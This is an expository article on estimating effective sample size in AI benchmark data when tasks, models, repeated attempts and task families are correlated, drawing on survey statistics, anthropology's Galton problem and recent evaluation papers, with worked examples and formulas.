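# Effective sample size in AI capability data: counting independent observations when tasks, models and generations are correlated

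## Task-by-model results and why correlated results count for less

The effective sample size of a set of correlated observations is the number of independent observations needed to answer a given question with the same precision. Survey statisticians, ecologists and anthropologists have long needed the idea because people in one household, plants in one plot and neighbouring societies resemble one another. Studies of AI capability also need it. They give many models the same tasks, such as programming exercises or mathematics problems, and record how often each model succeeds at each task. The resulting table can have thousands of entries, but because the entries are correlated, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. How much less depends on the correlations, which have to be measured.

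A *panel* is a table with tasks as rows and models as columns. Each entry, or *cell*, holds one model's success rate on one task. The rate comes from one or more *attempts*, which are single runs of the model on the task that end in success or failure. Evaluators often run several attempts per cell because a language model picks its words partly at random and can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

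Tasks can be related to one another, and so can models. A *task family* is a group of tasks built from the same template, code base or source, such as four bugs to fix in one piece of software. A model's *lineage* consists of the base models, training data and methods that went into it. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts the methods biologists use to build evolutionary trees, treating the text a model generates in a given context like the variant of a gene that an organism carries. Its trees recovered known relationships among openly available models, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A model's *generation* is its place in the sequence of releases over time.

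A hypothetical panel has 200 tasks, in 50 families of four, and 20 models, four from each of five developers. Each model attempts each task five times, which gives 4,000 task-model cells and 20,000 attempts. An analyst could defend setting the sample size n to the number of attempts (20,000), cells (4,000), tasks (200), families (50), models (20) or, less plausibly, developers (5). For the same spread in the data, an interval computed with n = 20,000 is about 63 times narrower than one computed with n = 5.

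### The variance of an average

Variance measures a quantity's spread as the average squared deviation from its mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Averaging many results reduces variance because some tasks come out high by luck and others low, so their deviations partly cancel. If n results are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. The square root of σ²/n is the standard error, which analysts use to build confidence intervals.

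Deviations from the mean cancel less in an average when the results are positively correlated, meaning that one tends to lie above its mean when the other does. The covariance of two results is the average product of their deviations, and the correlation ρ is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If both results have variance σ², their covariance is ρσ² and their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The second result therefore halves the variance when ρ = 0, but leaves it at σ² when ρ = 1 because it is then a copy of the first.

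The general case needs only some bookkeeping. The variance of a sum of n results is the sum of every entry in their n-by-n table of covariances. The diagonal has n entries, each equal to σ². Off the diagonal there are n(n − 1) entries, each equal to ρσ² if all pairs are equally correlated. Dividing the sum by n turns it into an average and divides the variance by n²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

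The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave it that name in 1965. Dividing the nominal count by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose one model attempts each of the 200 tasks in the invented panel once and succeeds on half of them, and suppose that any two results correlate at 0.1, which is weak enough to be hard to see in a scatter plot. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 200 results are worth 200/20.9, or about 9.6 independent ones. Treating the results as independent gives a 95% interval for the success rate of roughly 43% to 57%. The correct interval is about 18% to 82%.

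More tasks of the same sort would barely help. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Correlation between every pair | 20 results | 200 results | 4,000 results | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 66.9 | 97.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 9.98 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling on effective sample size can be explained by splitting each result into two parts, one shared by all members of a group and one specific to that result. The *intraclass correlation* is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. It is also the ordinary correlation between any two members of the group, since they have only the shared part in common. The specific parts increasingly cancel as more results are averaged, but the shared part stays the same. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average therefore never falls below a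 tenth of a single result's variance, which is the variance of an average of ten independent results.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies people's votes between two models' answers, solves the formula for the nominal number of judgments needed to reach a target effective size n₀. That number is n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ), which rises steeply as n₀ nears the ceiling. At a correlation of 0.1, an effective size of five takes nine judgments, an effective size of nine takes 81, and 9.9 takes 891. No number of judgments reaches ten. AI evaluators can easily run into this limit by drawing more and more answers from a model on the same problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) equates 256 samples per problem with about two independent observations for estimating a benchmark's mean score, so an interval that treats all 256 as independent is about eleven times too narrow.

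In real panels, correlations usually differ between pairs, but the formula still holds if the results have equal variances and ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. If results correlate within groups of m but not between groups, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m replaces the full count and ρ is the correlation within groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this version to safety tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and their paraphrases. At a correlation of 0.1, groups of ten give a design effect of 1.9, and groups of 25 give 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal count.

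In the invented panel, each family has only four tasks. A correlation of 0.1 within families and none between them gives a design effect of 1.3, so the 200 tasks are worth about 154 independent ones. The earlier case had the same correlation but a design effect of 9.6. The effect is smaller here because each task is correlated with only three others and not with the remaining 196. Weak correlation across the whole panel is easy to overlook, but it can reduce the effective sample size more than stronger correlation within small groups. A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of tasks would cut the 200 to about 67.

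Correlated results matter particularly in safety testing, where testers often want to draw conclusions from a clean record. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts. If 200 prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%. If the 200 are really 50 prompts in four interchangeable copies each, the chance is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60%, so a model that does misbehave will more likely than not produce a clean record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* acknowledges that using an effective sample size in this kind of calculation is only a first approximation. A statistical model of the clustering itself, such as the beta-binomial distribution the paper suggests, is better founded and also gives a higher chance of a clean record than assuming independence does.

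The correction for correlation can be very small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also recomputed the standard errors for votes on Arena, a public site for comparing models, to allow for correlation among votes on the same prompt. The variance hardly changed, with a median ratio of 1.000, because users of the site almost never judge the same prompt twice.

### Galton's problem and pseudo-replication

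The difficulty is older than AI. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, a study of marriage customs, to the Anthropological Institute in London. He tabulated the customs of roughly 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", customs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. For example, some thirty peoples named a parent after the child ("father of Mary"). In 22 of them the husband also lived with his wife's family, "where accident might fairly have given eleven". Tylor read such coincidences as signs of causes acting on all of mankind, and of a general sequence through which societies develop.

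Francis Galton, the statistician, was in the audience and objected. Two societies might share a pair of customs because one borrowed both from the other, or because both inherited them from a common ancestor. In either case, the second society would provide no confirmation. The institute's journal printed his remarks the following year as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) paraphrases his point that traits from a common source are duplicate copies of one original.

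The design effect quantifies the objection. If Tylor's peoples were independent, 22 coincidences against an expected eleven would be an excess of three to four standard deviations. If the peoples instead came in groups of four, and each group had copied its customs from a single ancestor, the design effect would be 4 and the standard error would double. The excess would then be somewhat under two standard deviations, which is no longer strong evidence even though 22 is still twice the expected count.

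Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces how comparative biology and linguistics each arrived at it in separate literatures. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reviewed 100 highly cited studies that use countries as data points. Only 42% of those on economic development and 8% of those on cultural values made any attempt to control for the dependence between countries. They also simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables were each strongly clustered by geography but had no causal link. Ordinary regression found a "significant" relationship in as many as 77% of the simulated datasets, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%. When the variables were clustered by cultural ancestry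 instead, the figure was 36%.

Bromham and colleagues argue, I think rightly, that leaving out an uncertain correction is not the more cautious choice, even if nobody knows the true family tree of cultures. In their example, an analysis without a correction assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

 That is a strong assumption about the tree, and plainly a false one. An approximate correction is better than treating every case as unrelated.

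Ecologists call the error of counting copies as new evidence *pseudoreplication*. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, explains it with bags of maple leaves. A researcher wants to know whether leaves rot faster on a lake bed at a depth of one metre or ten. The researcher places eight bags at a single spot at each depth and finds a significant difference. This shows that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed as much. The eight bags at each spot measure that spot very precisely, but they don't measure how much spots at the same depth vary, which the researcher needs to know to make a claim about depth.

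Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudo-replication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. Hurlbert attributes the error to a mismatch between the data and the hypothesis, so the data themselves may be fine. Sixteen bags at two spots are a good basis for a claim about those two spots. Similarly, eight tasks from one code base can show that one model beats another on that code base, but they are a poor basis for a claim about programming in general.

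*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the same warning to AI evaluation. Repeated answers to one question are not independent draws, so the analyst should average them, then compute the standard error across questions. In a ranking of models, each model is a cluster, and there are usually few of them. According to *GYROval*, with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have a true rate of 8% to 12%, even after a standard correction for clustering. The invented panel has 20 models, the most that this estimate covers.

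### Where the dependence comes from

Results in an AI panel can partly repeat each other across tasks, models and generations. Tasks in one family share templates, code and often a scoring method, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve the others. Models from the same developer, and sometimes from different developers, share base models, training data and methods, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Each generation builds on the one before, so a new release that continues a trend partly repeats the previous release's results.

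## The effective number depends on the question asked

The invented panel has no single effective sample size. Its results could determine one model's score on 200 particular tasks almost exactly and still provide little evidence about AI models in general. An effective sample size therefore needs a *target quantity*, which is whatever the analyst uses the data to estimate, and a population, which is the full set of tasks or models that the conclusion covers. Given both, the definition is

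$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{one independent observation})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{estimate})}.$$

Both variances measure how much a result would change if someone repeated the study. If a single attempt has a variance of 0.25 and the estimate from all the data has a variance of 0.001, the data give as much precision as 250 independent attempts.

For a simple average of n results with equal variances, the definition gives the earlier formula in a form that lets each pair have its own correlation:

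$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}}.$$

The sum covers the whole n-by-n table of correlations, including each result's correlation of 1 with itself. If the results are all copies of one another, the sum is n² and the effective size is 1, as *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data* (2026) points out. If the scores of the 20 models in the invented panel correlate at 0.5 within a developer and not at all between developers, each model contributes 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the sum. The total is then 50, and the effective size is 400/50 = 8 independent models.

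This formula applies only to averages. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) defines a similar count for estimating a mean across species related by evolution. The paper calls this count "not completely satisfactory" for its own purpose and proposes alternatives.

### Fixed and sampled tasks

An analyst could ask at least five questions about the invented panel. They differ in what a repeat of the study would keep the same and what it would sample again.

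| Question | What a repeat would draw afresh | What limits precision |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score on these exact tasks | Attempts | Luck in 1,000 attempts |
| One model's score on new tasks of the kind | Attempts and tasks | 200 tasks in 50 families |
| The difference between two models on new tasks | Attempts and tasks | How unevenly the gap between them varies across the 200 tasks |
| The average of models in general on these tasks | Attempts and models | 20 models from five developers |
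| The yearly trend | Attempts and models | The number of separate releases and their spread over time |

Statisticians call part of an experiment *fixed* if a repeat would keep it the same, and treat it as a sample if a repeat would draw it afresh. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats tasks as fixed when the benchmark itself is of interest, such as when reporting a score on a published set of problems. Tasks are a sample when they stand in for a wider population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test with published questions as a case where only the specific questions matter. Most benchmarks differ because people read their scores as evidence of an underlying ability.

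The choice can greatly change the effective size. Suppose one model in the invented panel succeeds on half its attempts, so a single attempt on a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose also that differences in difficulty between tasks account for 0.20 of this variance, and luck between attempts at the same task accounts for the other 0.05. This example ignores task families for now.

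If the tasks are fixed, only luck in the attempts contributes to the variance of the score, which is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and an effective size of 5,000, five times the number of attempts the model made. The effective size is larger because it is measured against independent attempts at tasks picked at random from the 200, where chance also decides how often the hard ones come up. Giving every task exactly five attempts removes that source of variation. Ye describes the extreme case, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is the same in every repeat, so its effective size is infinite.

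If the tasks are a sample, the variance is (0.20 + 0.05/5)/200 = 0.00105. The standard error rises to 3.2 points and the effective size falls to 238 attempts. Even unlimited attempts at the same 200 tasks would raise the effective size only to 250.

Real data show a similar gap. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the same 99 problems. Since an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the 495 runs were equivalent to roughly 120 independent runs for new problems and 1,900 for the fixed set.

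### Fixed and sampled models

Researchers must also choose whether to treat models as fixed or as a sample of capable models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses three language models to rate how appropriately second-language learners express themselves. Treating the three as fixed raises the reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. According to the tutorial, the higher figure supports only a claim about how these three models judge, not how any capable model would, and researchers should state which claim they are making.

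Suppose an evaluator had unlimited tasks but only two models to test. The evaluator could measure each model's score, and the difference between them, to any desired precision. If the scores were 40% and 60%, the gap would be 20 points with negligible error. But an estimate of the average score across models in general would still rest on two observations. Its standard error would be 10 points, and the usual 95% interval for a sample of two would extend about 127 points on either side of 50%, which is more than the whole scale. If the two models shared a lineage, the effective number of observations would be less than two.

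Suppose a developer re-releases an exact copy of one of the 20 models under a new name, and evaluators run the copy five times on each task. Those runs are equivalent to five more attempts per task by the original model. They double the effective size for estimating the model's score on these exact tasks, from 5,000 to 10,000, but raise it only from 238 to 244 for estimating its score on new tasks.

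Adding the copy makes the plain average a less precise estimate of the average for models in general, because it counts one model twice. Suppose the 20 original models are independent and there are enough tasks that only differences between models matter. Without the copy, the effective size is 20. With it, the correlation table for 21 models sums to 23, because the copy and its original correlate perfectly, and the effective size falls to 21²/23, or about 19.2.

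It is also unclear what population "models in general" refers to. Developers choose what to release and evaluators choose what to test, so the 20 models are not a random sample. Estimating a yearly trend also depends on how spread out the release dates are. If all 20 models came out in the same month, adding more tasks would not reveal a trend.

### When correlation helps

Correlation lowers precision when an analyst adds results together, but it raises precision when the analyst subtracts one from another. Suppose models A and B attempt the same n tasks, their results have equal variance σ², and the two results on a task correlate at ρ. The difference between their average scores then has variance

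$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A}-\bar{B}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

If each model instead attempted its own separate set of n tasks, the variance of the difference in their mean scores would be 2σ²/n. Using n shared tasks therefore gives the same precision as using n/(1 − ρ) separate tasks per model. At a correlation of 0.5, comparing two models on the same 200 tasks is as precise as giving each model its own 400 independent tasks. An unusually hard task lowers both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

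The two models produce 400 results on the 200 tasks. These are equivalent to 800 independent results for estimating the difference between the models' scores, but only about 267 for estimating the average of their scores on new tasks, where the design effect is 1.5.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this *paired comparison* wherever two models have answered the same questions, but the paper's worked example contains an error. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5, no random variation between attempts at the same question, and a variance of 1/12 for each model, and reports that pairing reduces the variance of a single question's difference from 1/6 to 1/9. The paper's own formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so pairing halves the variance. The same error affects a sample-size calculation, which gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference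 80% of the time; the corrected number is about 727.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation near 0.5. This pattern fails on multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance, because different models' lucky guesses on the same question are unrelated.

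Pairing removes the variation caused by difficulty that two models share, but not the chance variation between attempts, so repeated attempts help more once the comparison is paired. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that solve about half of them. With one attempt per problem, the gap between the models must be 11 points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison, and 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many attempts lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

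*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to any number of models with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to the paired test for two models. But pairing can't distinguish models whose scores are too close for the number of questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined five small open models on four benchmarks. In seven comparisons, the models scored within two points of each other. None of the four statistical tests found a difference in six of these. In the seventh, the tests disagreed, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 on either side of the usual threshold.

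Pairing helps only with claims about new tasks. If the tasks are fixed, their difficulty adds no variance to either score, so subtracting the scores has nothing to cancel.

### Does correlation by itself call for a correction?

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to adjust for clusters such as states or villages depends on how researchers drew the sample and, in studies of a treatment, on how the treatment was distributed across clusters. They argue that correlation within clusters is not enough to decide, and that economists are mistaken to adjust whenever it makes a difference, as they often do.

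Their simplest example is the average of some variable in a random sample of people. Each person is sampled independently of the others, so the ordinary standard error is correct even though people from the same region may resemble one another. That resemblance makes the adjusted standard error larger than it should be.

The invented panel shows how much can depend on the sampling. Suppose one model attempts each of the 200 tasks once, a tenth of the variance lies between families, and the question is how it would score on new tasks. The same data file could have three effective sizes:

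- If the benchmark's builders drew 50 families at random from thousands and then four tasks from each, the tasks are worth about 154 independent ones, as in the earlier calculation.
- If they drew 200 tasks at random from one large pool without regard to family, the tasks are worth 200.
- If the 50 families are equal in size and are the only ones of interest, and the builders drew four tasks at random from each, the tasks are worth 200/0.9, or about 222. Differences between families no longer add any uncertainty, because every family is present in its proper share.

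The scores don't show which case applies. Abadie and colleagues make the same point about their own framework, in which the data can show how much clusters differ, but researchers need outside information to know what fraction of all clusters they sampled.

The choice can greatly change the standard error. Abadie and colleagues analysed the earnings of 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census, grouped into 50 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, DC. For the effect of attending college, clustering by state made the standard error about 22 times larger. Their own method, which accounts for the data including every state, made it about three times larger.

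*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, does not adopt this framework. It keeps to the older "model-based" view, which treats the data as one outcome of a random process that could have produced others. On that view, a shock common to a whole cluster is part of the uncertainty even if the sample includes every cluster. But it is hard to say what the other outcomes would have been. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that when the clusters are the 50 US states, it is often unclear what larger population they could have come from.

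The best objection to Abadie and colleagues' argument is that hand-built benchmarks usually have no sampling design for it to use. Benchmark developers write the tasks they can think of, or collect what is easy to find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling. Even Zhou and colleagues, who followed a clear rule by taking the most recent LeetCode problems, acknowledge that these are a complete record of one period and not a random draw from a population. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) discusses the same step from sample to population in social research, and the abstract of the 2012 version calls inference from convenience samples "a risky business".

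An analyst therefore can't skip the adjustment by claiming that the tasks are a random sample. Adjusting for families is the better default for claims about new tasks. Builders often pick a code base or template first and then make several tasks from it, which resembles sampling clusters. A claim about programming in general also covers far more code bases than any benchmark contains, and when the sampled fraction of clusters is tiny, Abadie and colleagues' formula agrees with the usual adjustment. Claims about the benchmark itself need no adjustment for families. Neither choice corrects for biased selection. If the builders favoured code bases that suit current models, the estimate will be too high, however wide its interval is.

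### Unequal weights and simulation chains

Analysts sometimes give some results more weight than others, for example to keep a large group of tasks from dominating an average. With independent results of equal variance and weights w, the effective size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

If 20 of the 200 tasks have a weight of 10 and the other 180 have a weight of 1, the weights sum to 380 and their squares to 2,180, so the effective sample size is about 66. The 20 heavy tasks carry more than half of the total weight, so chance variation in their scores has a large effect on the average.

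This formula measures only how much uneven weights reduce the effective size and does not account for correlation. With the copied model, it gives an effective size of 21 if all 21 models count equally, and 20.5 if the copy and its original count half each. The true figures are 19.2 and 20, so the formula gives the higher value to the worse weighting. To include the correlations, the denominator becomes the sum of w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>ρ<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs, again including each result paired with itself, which corrects the error.

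Statistical software also reports an "effective sample size" for simulated values. Many programs fit a model by simulating a long chain of plausible values for an unknown quantity, with each value close to the one before. The effective size of a chain of n values is n/(1 + 2Σρ<sub>k</sub>), where ρ<sub>k</sub> is the correlation between values k steps apart. The same formula applies to correlated data, and *M-CaStLe* (2026) uses it for neighbouring points on a grid of space-time measurements. In a simulation, however, n is the number of generated values, so running the program for longer raises the effective size without adding a task or a model. The software can therefore report 10,000 for a panel of only two models.

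## Repeated attempts, task families and shared scoring

The effective sample sizes calculated so far used illustrative correlations. In real evaluation data, the easiest correlation to measure is the one between repeated attempts by one model at the same task.

### Attempts at the same task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p, which differs from task to task, and its attempts at that task are otherwise independent, like tosses of one biased coin. An attempt Y scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of an attempt at a randomly chosen task then has two parts:

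$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)].$$

Var(p) is the spread of success probabilities between tasks. The other part is luck. One toss of a coin with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and E averages this over the tasks. Two attempts at the same task have p in common but not their luck, so their covariance is Var(p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the intraclass correlation:

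$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}.$$

ρ would be 0 if a model had a 50% chance on every task, and 1 if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest. In the second case, repeating a task would add no information. In the invented panel, the variance is 0.20 between tasks and 0.05 within them, so ρ is 0.8. Five attempts per task give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the model's 1,000 attempts are equivalent to 238 independent ones, as before.

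Estimating the two parts separately requires more than one attempt per task, because p can't be observed directly. If a model solves a task three times in five, its observed rate is 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 is a first estimate of p(1 − p). Such estimates are slightly too small on average, because the rate comes from the same five attempts. Multiplying by 5/4 removes the bias and gives 0.30. The average of these corrected estimates over all tasks estimates the luck. The variance of the observed rates overestimates Var(p) by a fifth of the luck on average, so the analyst subtracts that fifth.

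Zhou and colleagues made these estimates for their LeetCode data, which contain 15,840 scored runs across two prompts, one detailed and one minimal. With the detailed prompt, the median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, excluding two models that ran under different settings.

A correlation of 0.744 gives a design effect of 3.98 for five runs, so pooling a model's 495 runs makes the interval for new problems about half as wide as it should be. The predicted ratio of the correct width to the pooled width is √3.98, or 1.99. Zhou and colleagues measured 2.05 with a *bootstrap*, which redraws the data many times with replacement and recomputes the score each time.

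Much of the ranking remains uncertain even with correct intervals. When 16 models were ranked by score, even a paired comparison could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level. The order of the top three models was unresolved.

More runs per problem would not have helped much. Repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ρ, the ceiling on effective sample size from the first section. The median of 1/ρ here was 1.34, so however often the median model attempts a problem, its runs are worth at most about 1.34 independent ones. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the most variable results. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to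 average out.

The ceiling depends on the mix of tasks. Miller considers a hypothetical benchmark whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Var(p) is then 1/12 and the variance from luck is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3 and the ceiling is 3. Two attempts per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Repeated attempts help more when many tasks are of middling difficulty than when most are trivial or hopeless for the model.

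The ceiling also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and warn that their figures may not hold at others. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of luck. If the questions in Miller's example are true-or-false, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1. This removes the luck but triples Var(p), from 1/12 to 1/4. A single attempt has a variance of 1/4 with or without the change, but at temperature zero repeated attempts don't reduce it.

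Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks usually gives a more precise estimate of performance on new tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) compares two ways to divide 400 runs when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

This comparison assumes that extra tasks are free. Good tasks can cost far more than runs, and Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task when a task costs c<sub>p</sub> and a run costs c<sub>g</sub>:

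$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem is best when a problem costs about 88 times as much. They see a stronger reason to repeat runs in the fact that nobody can calculate ρ without at least two runs per problem.

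### Task families and clustered standard errors

Tasks in the same family add further correlation. Suppose one model's results on any two tasks from the same family in the invented panel correlate at 0.5. With four tasks per family, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so each family counts as 1.6 independent tasks and the full set of 200 counts as 80.

In practice the correlation is unknown and may differ between families. *Clustered standard errors*, which Miller recommends for benchmarks with related questions, avoid the need to estimate it:

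1. Subtract the model's average score from its score on each task.
2. Add up these deviations within each family.
3. Square each family's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of tasks.

In symbols, with s<sub>i</sub> for the score on task i and c for a family,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

Deviations tend to cancel in a family's total when its tasks are unrelated, but they add up when the tasks are alike, and squaring the total magnifies them. For example, suppose a model attempts eight tasks in four pairs, solving both tasks in two pairs and neither task in the other two. Every deviation is +0.5 or −0.5, so each pair's total is +1 or −1. The squares of these totals sum to 4, and the standard error is √4/8, or 0.25. Treating the eight tasks as unrelated gives 0.18. The standard error is larger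 by a factor of √2 when the pairing is counted, as expected from halving the sample size, because each pair is effectively one observation.

Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM poses each mathematics problem in ten languages. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio in the table.

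| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size for estimating a model's average score is about a third of RACE-H's.

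*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that accounts for clusters with a bootstrap that redraws whole task families instead of single tasks, so related tasks enter or leave each sample together. The same method applies to repeated attempts if each task is treated as a cluster of attempts.

Clustering can also matter in paired comparisons. Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that two models share, but if one model is especially good at certain task families, the differences within a family are still correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models. With subjects as clusters, that number rose to six, and two gaps that had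 seemed comfortably resolved would have needed more than three times as many questions. Six is the right count for a claim about new subjects, but four is closer for a claim about a new edition of the test with the same 14 subjects.

Analysts also have to find the level at which tasks are related, which may be higher than it looks. GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics, generates many variants of each problem from 250 templates, but those templates come from only 100 original questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether one part of this benchmark could predict the precision of scores on another. The first split separated templates within each difficulty level, but most of the original questions behind the first part also appeared in the second at another difficulty level. Qiu then split the data by original question. Clustering by template also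 treats related tasks as independent if two templates share an original question.

Correlation within a task family can be strong. For one small mathematics model, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same GSM-Symbolic template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but the share that contained the correct score fell from 99% to 51%.

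The textbook design effect for ten variants per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. This predicts that the standard deviation of the score should grow by a factor of 2.8, but on held-out problems it grew by 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas a draw of 100 templates used up a large part of the supply here. That made the score from 100 templates unusually stable and increased the measured ratio. Once Qiu accounted for the limited supply, the prediction was almost exact.

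The correlation also depends on the statistic. If a problem counts as solved when any of 16 attempts succeeds, the median estimate of the correlation in Qiu's data drops to 0.28, with values from 0 to 0.61 depending on the split. Widening the intervals by the estimated design effect worked for the average success rate but left them too narrow for this any-of-16 measure.

### Benchmarks with few clusters

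SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, draws its 500 software problems unevenly from 12 code repositories. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), 231 come from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx and one from Flask.

Results on SWE-bench Verified are only weakly correlated within a repository. Qiu analysed 129 public submissions and found a median correlation of 0.034, far below the 0.74 for templates. But the clusters are large. When clusters differ in size, the m in the design effect becomes Σm²/Σm, the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen task belongs to. Here it is about 129, although the average repository has 42 tasks. The design effect is 1 + 128 × 0.034, or about 5.4, so for a claim about new repositories the 500 tasks are equivalent to roughly 93 independent tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most submissions, which puts the effective size anywhere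 from about 260 down to about 50.

Clustered standard errors should account for this, but they become unreliable when there are few clusters. In the eight-task example, if the model had solved exactly one task in each pair, the deviations from the mean would have summed to zero within every pair, and the standard error would have been zero. Such coincidences average out over hundreds of families, but when there are only a handful, a few squared totals determine the estimate.

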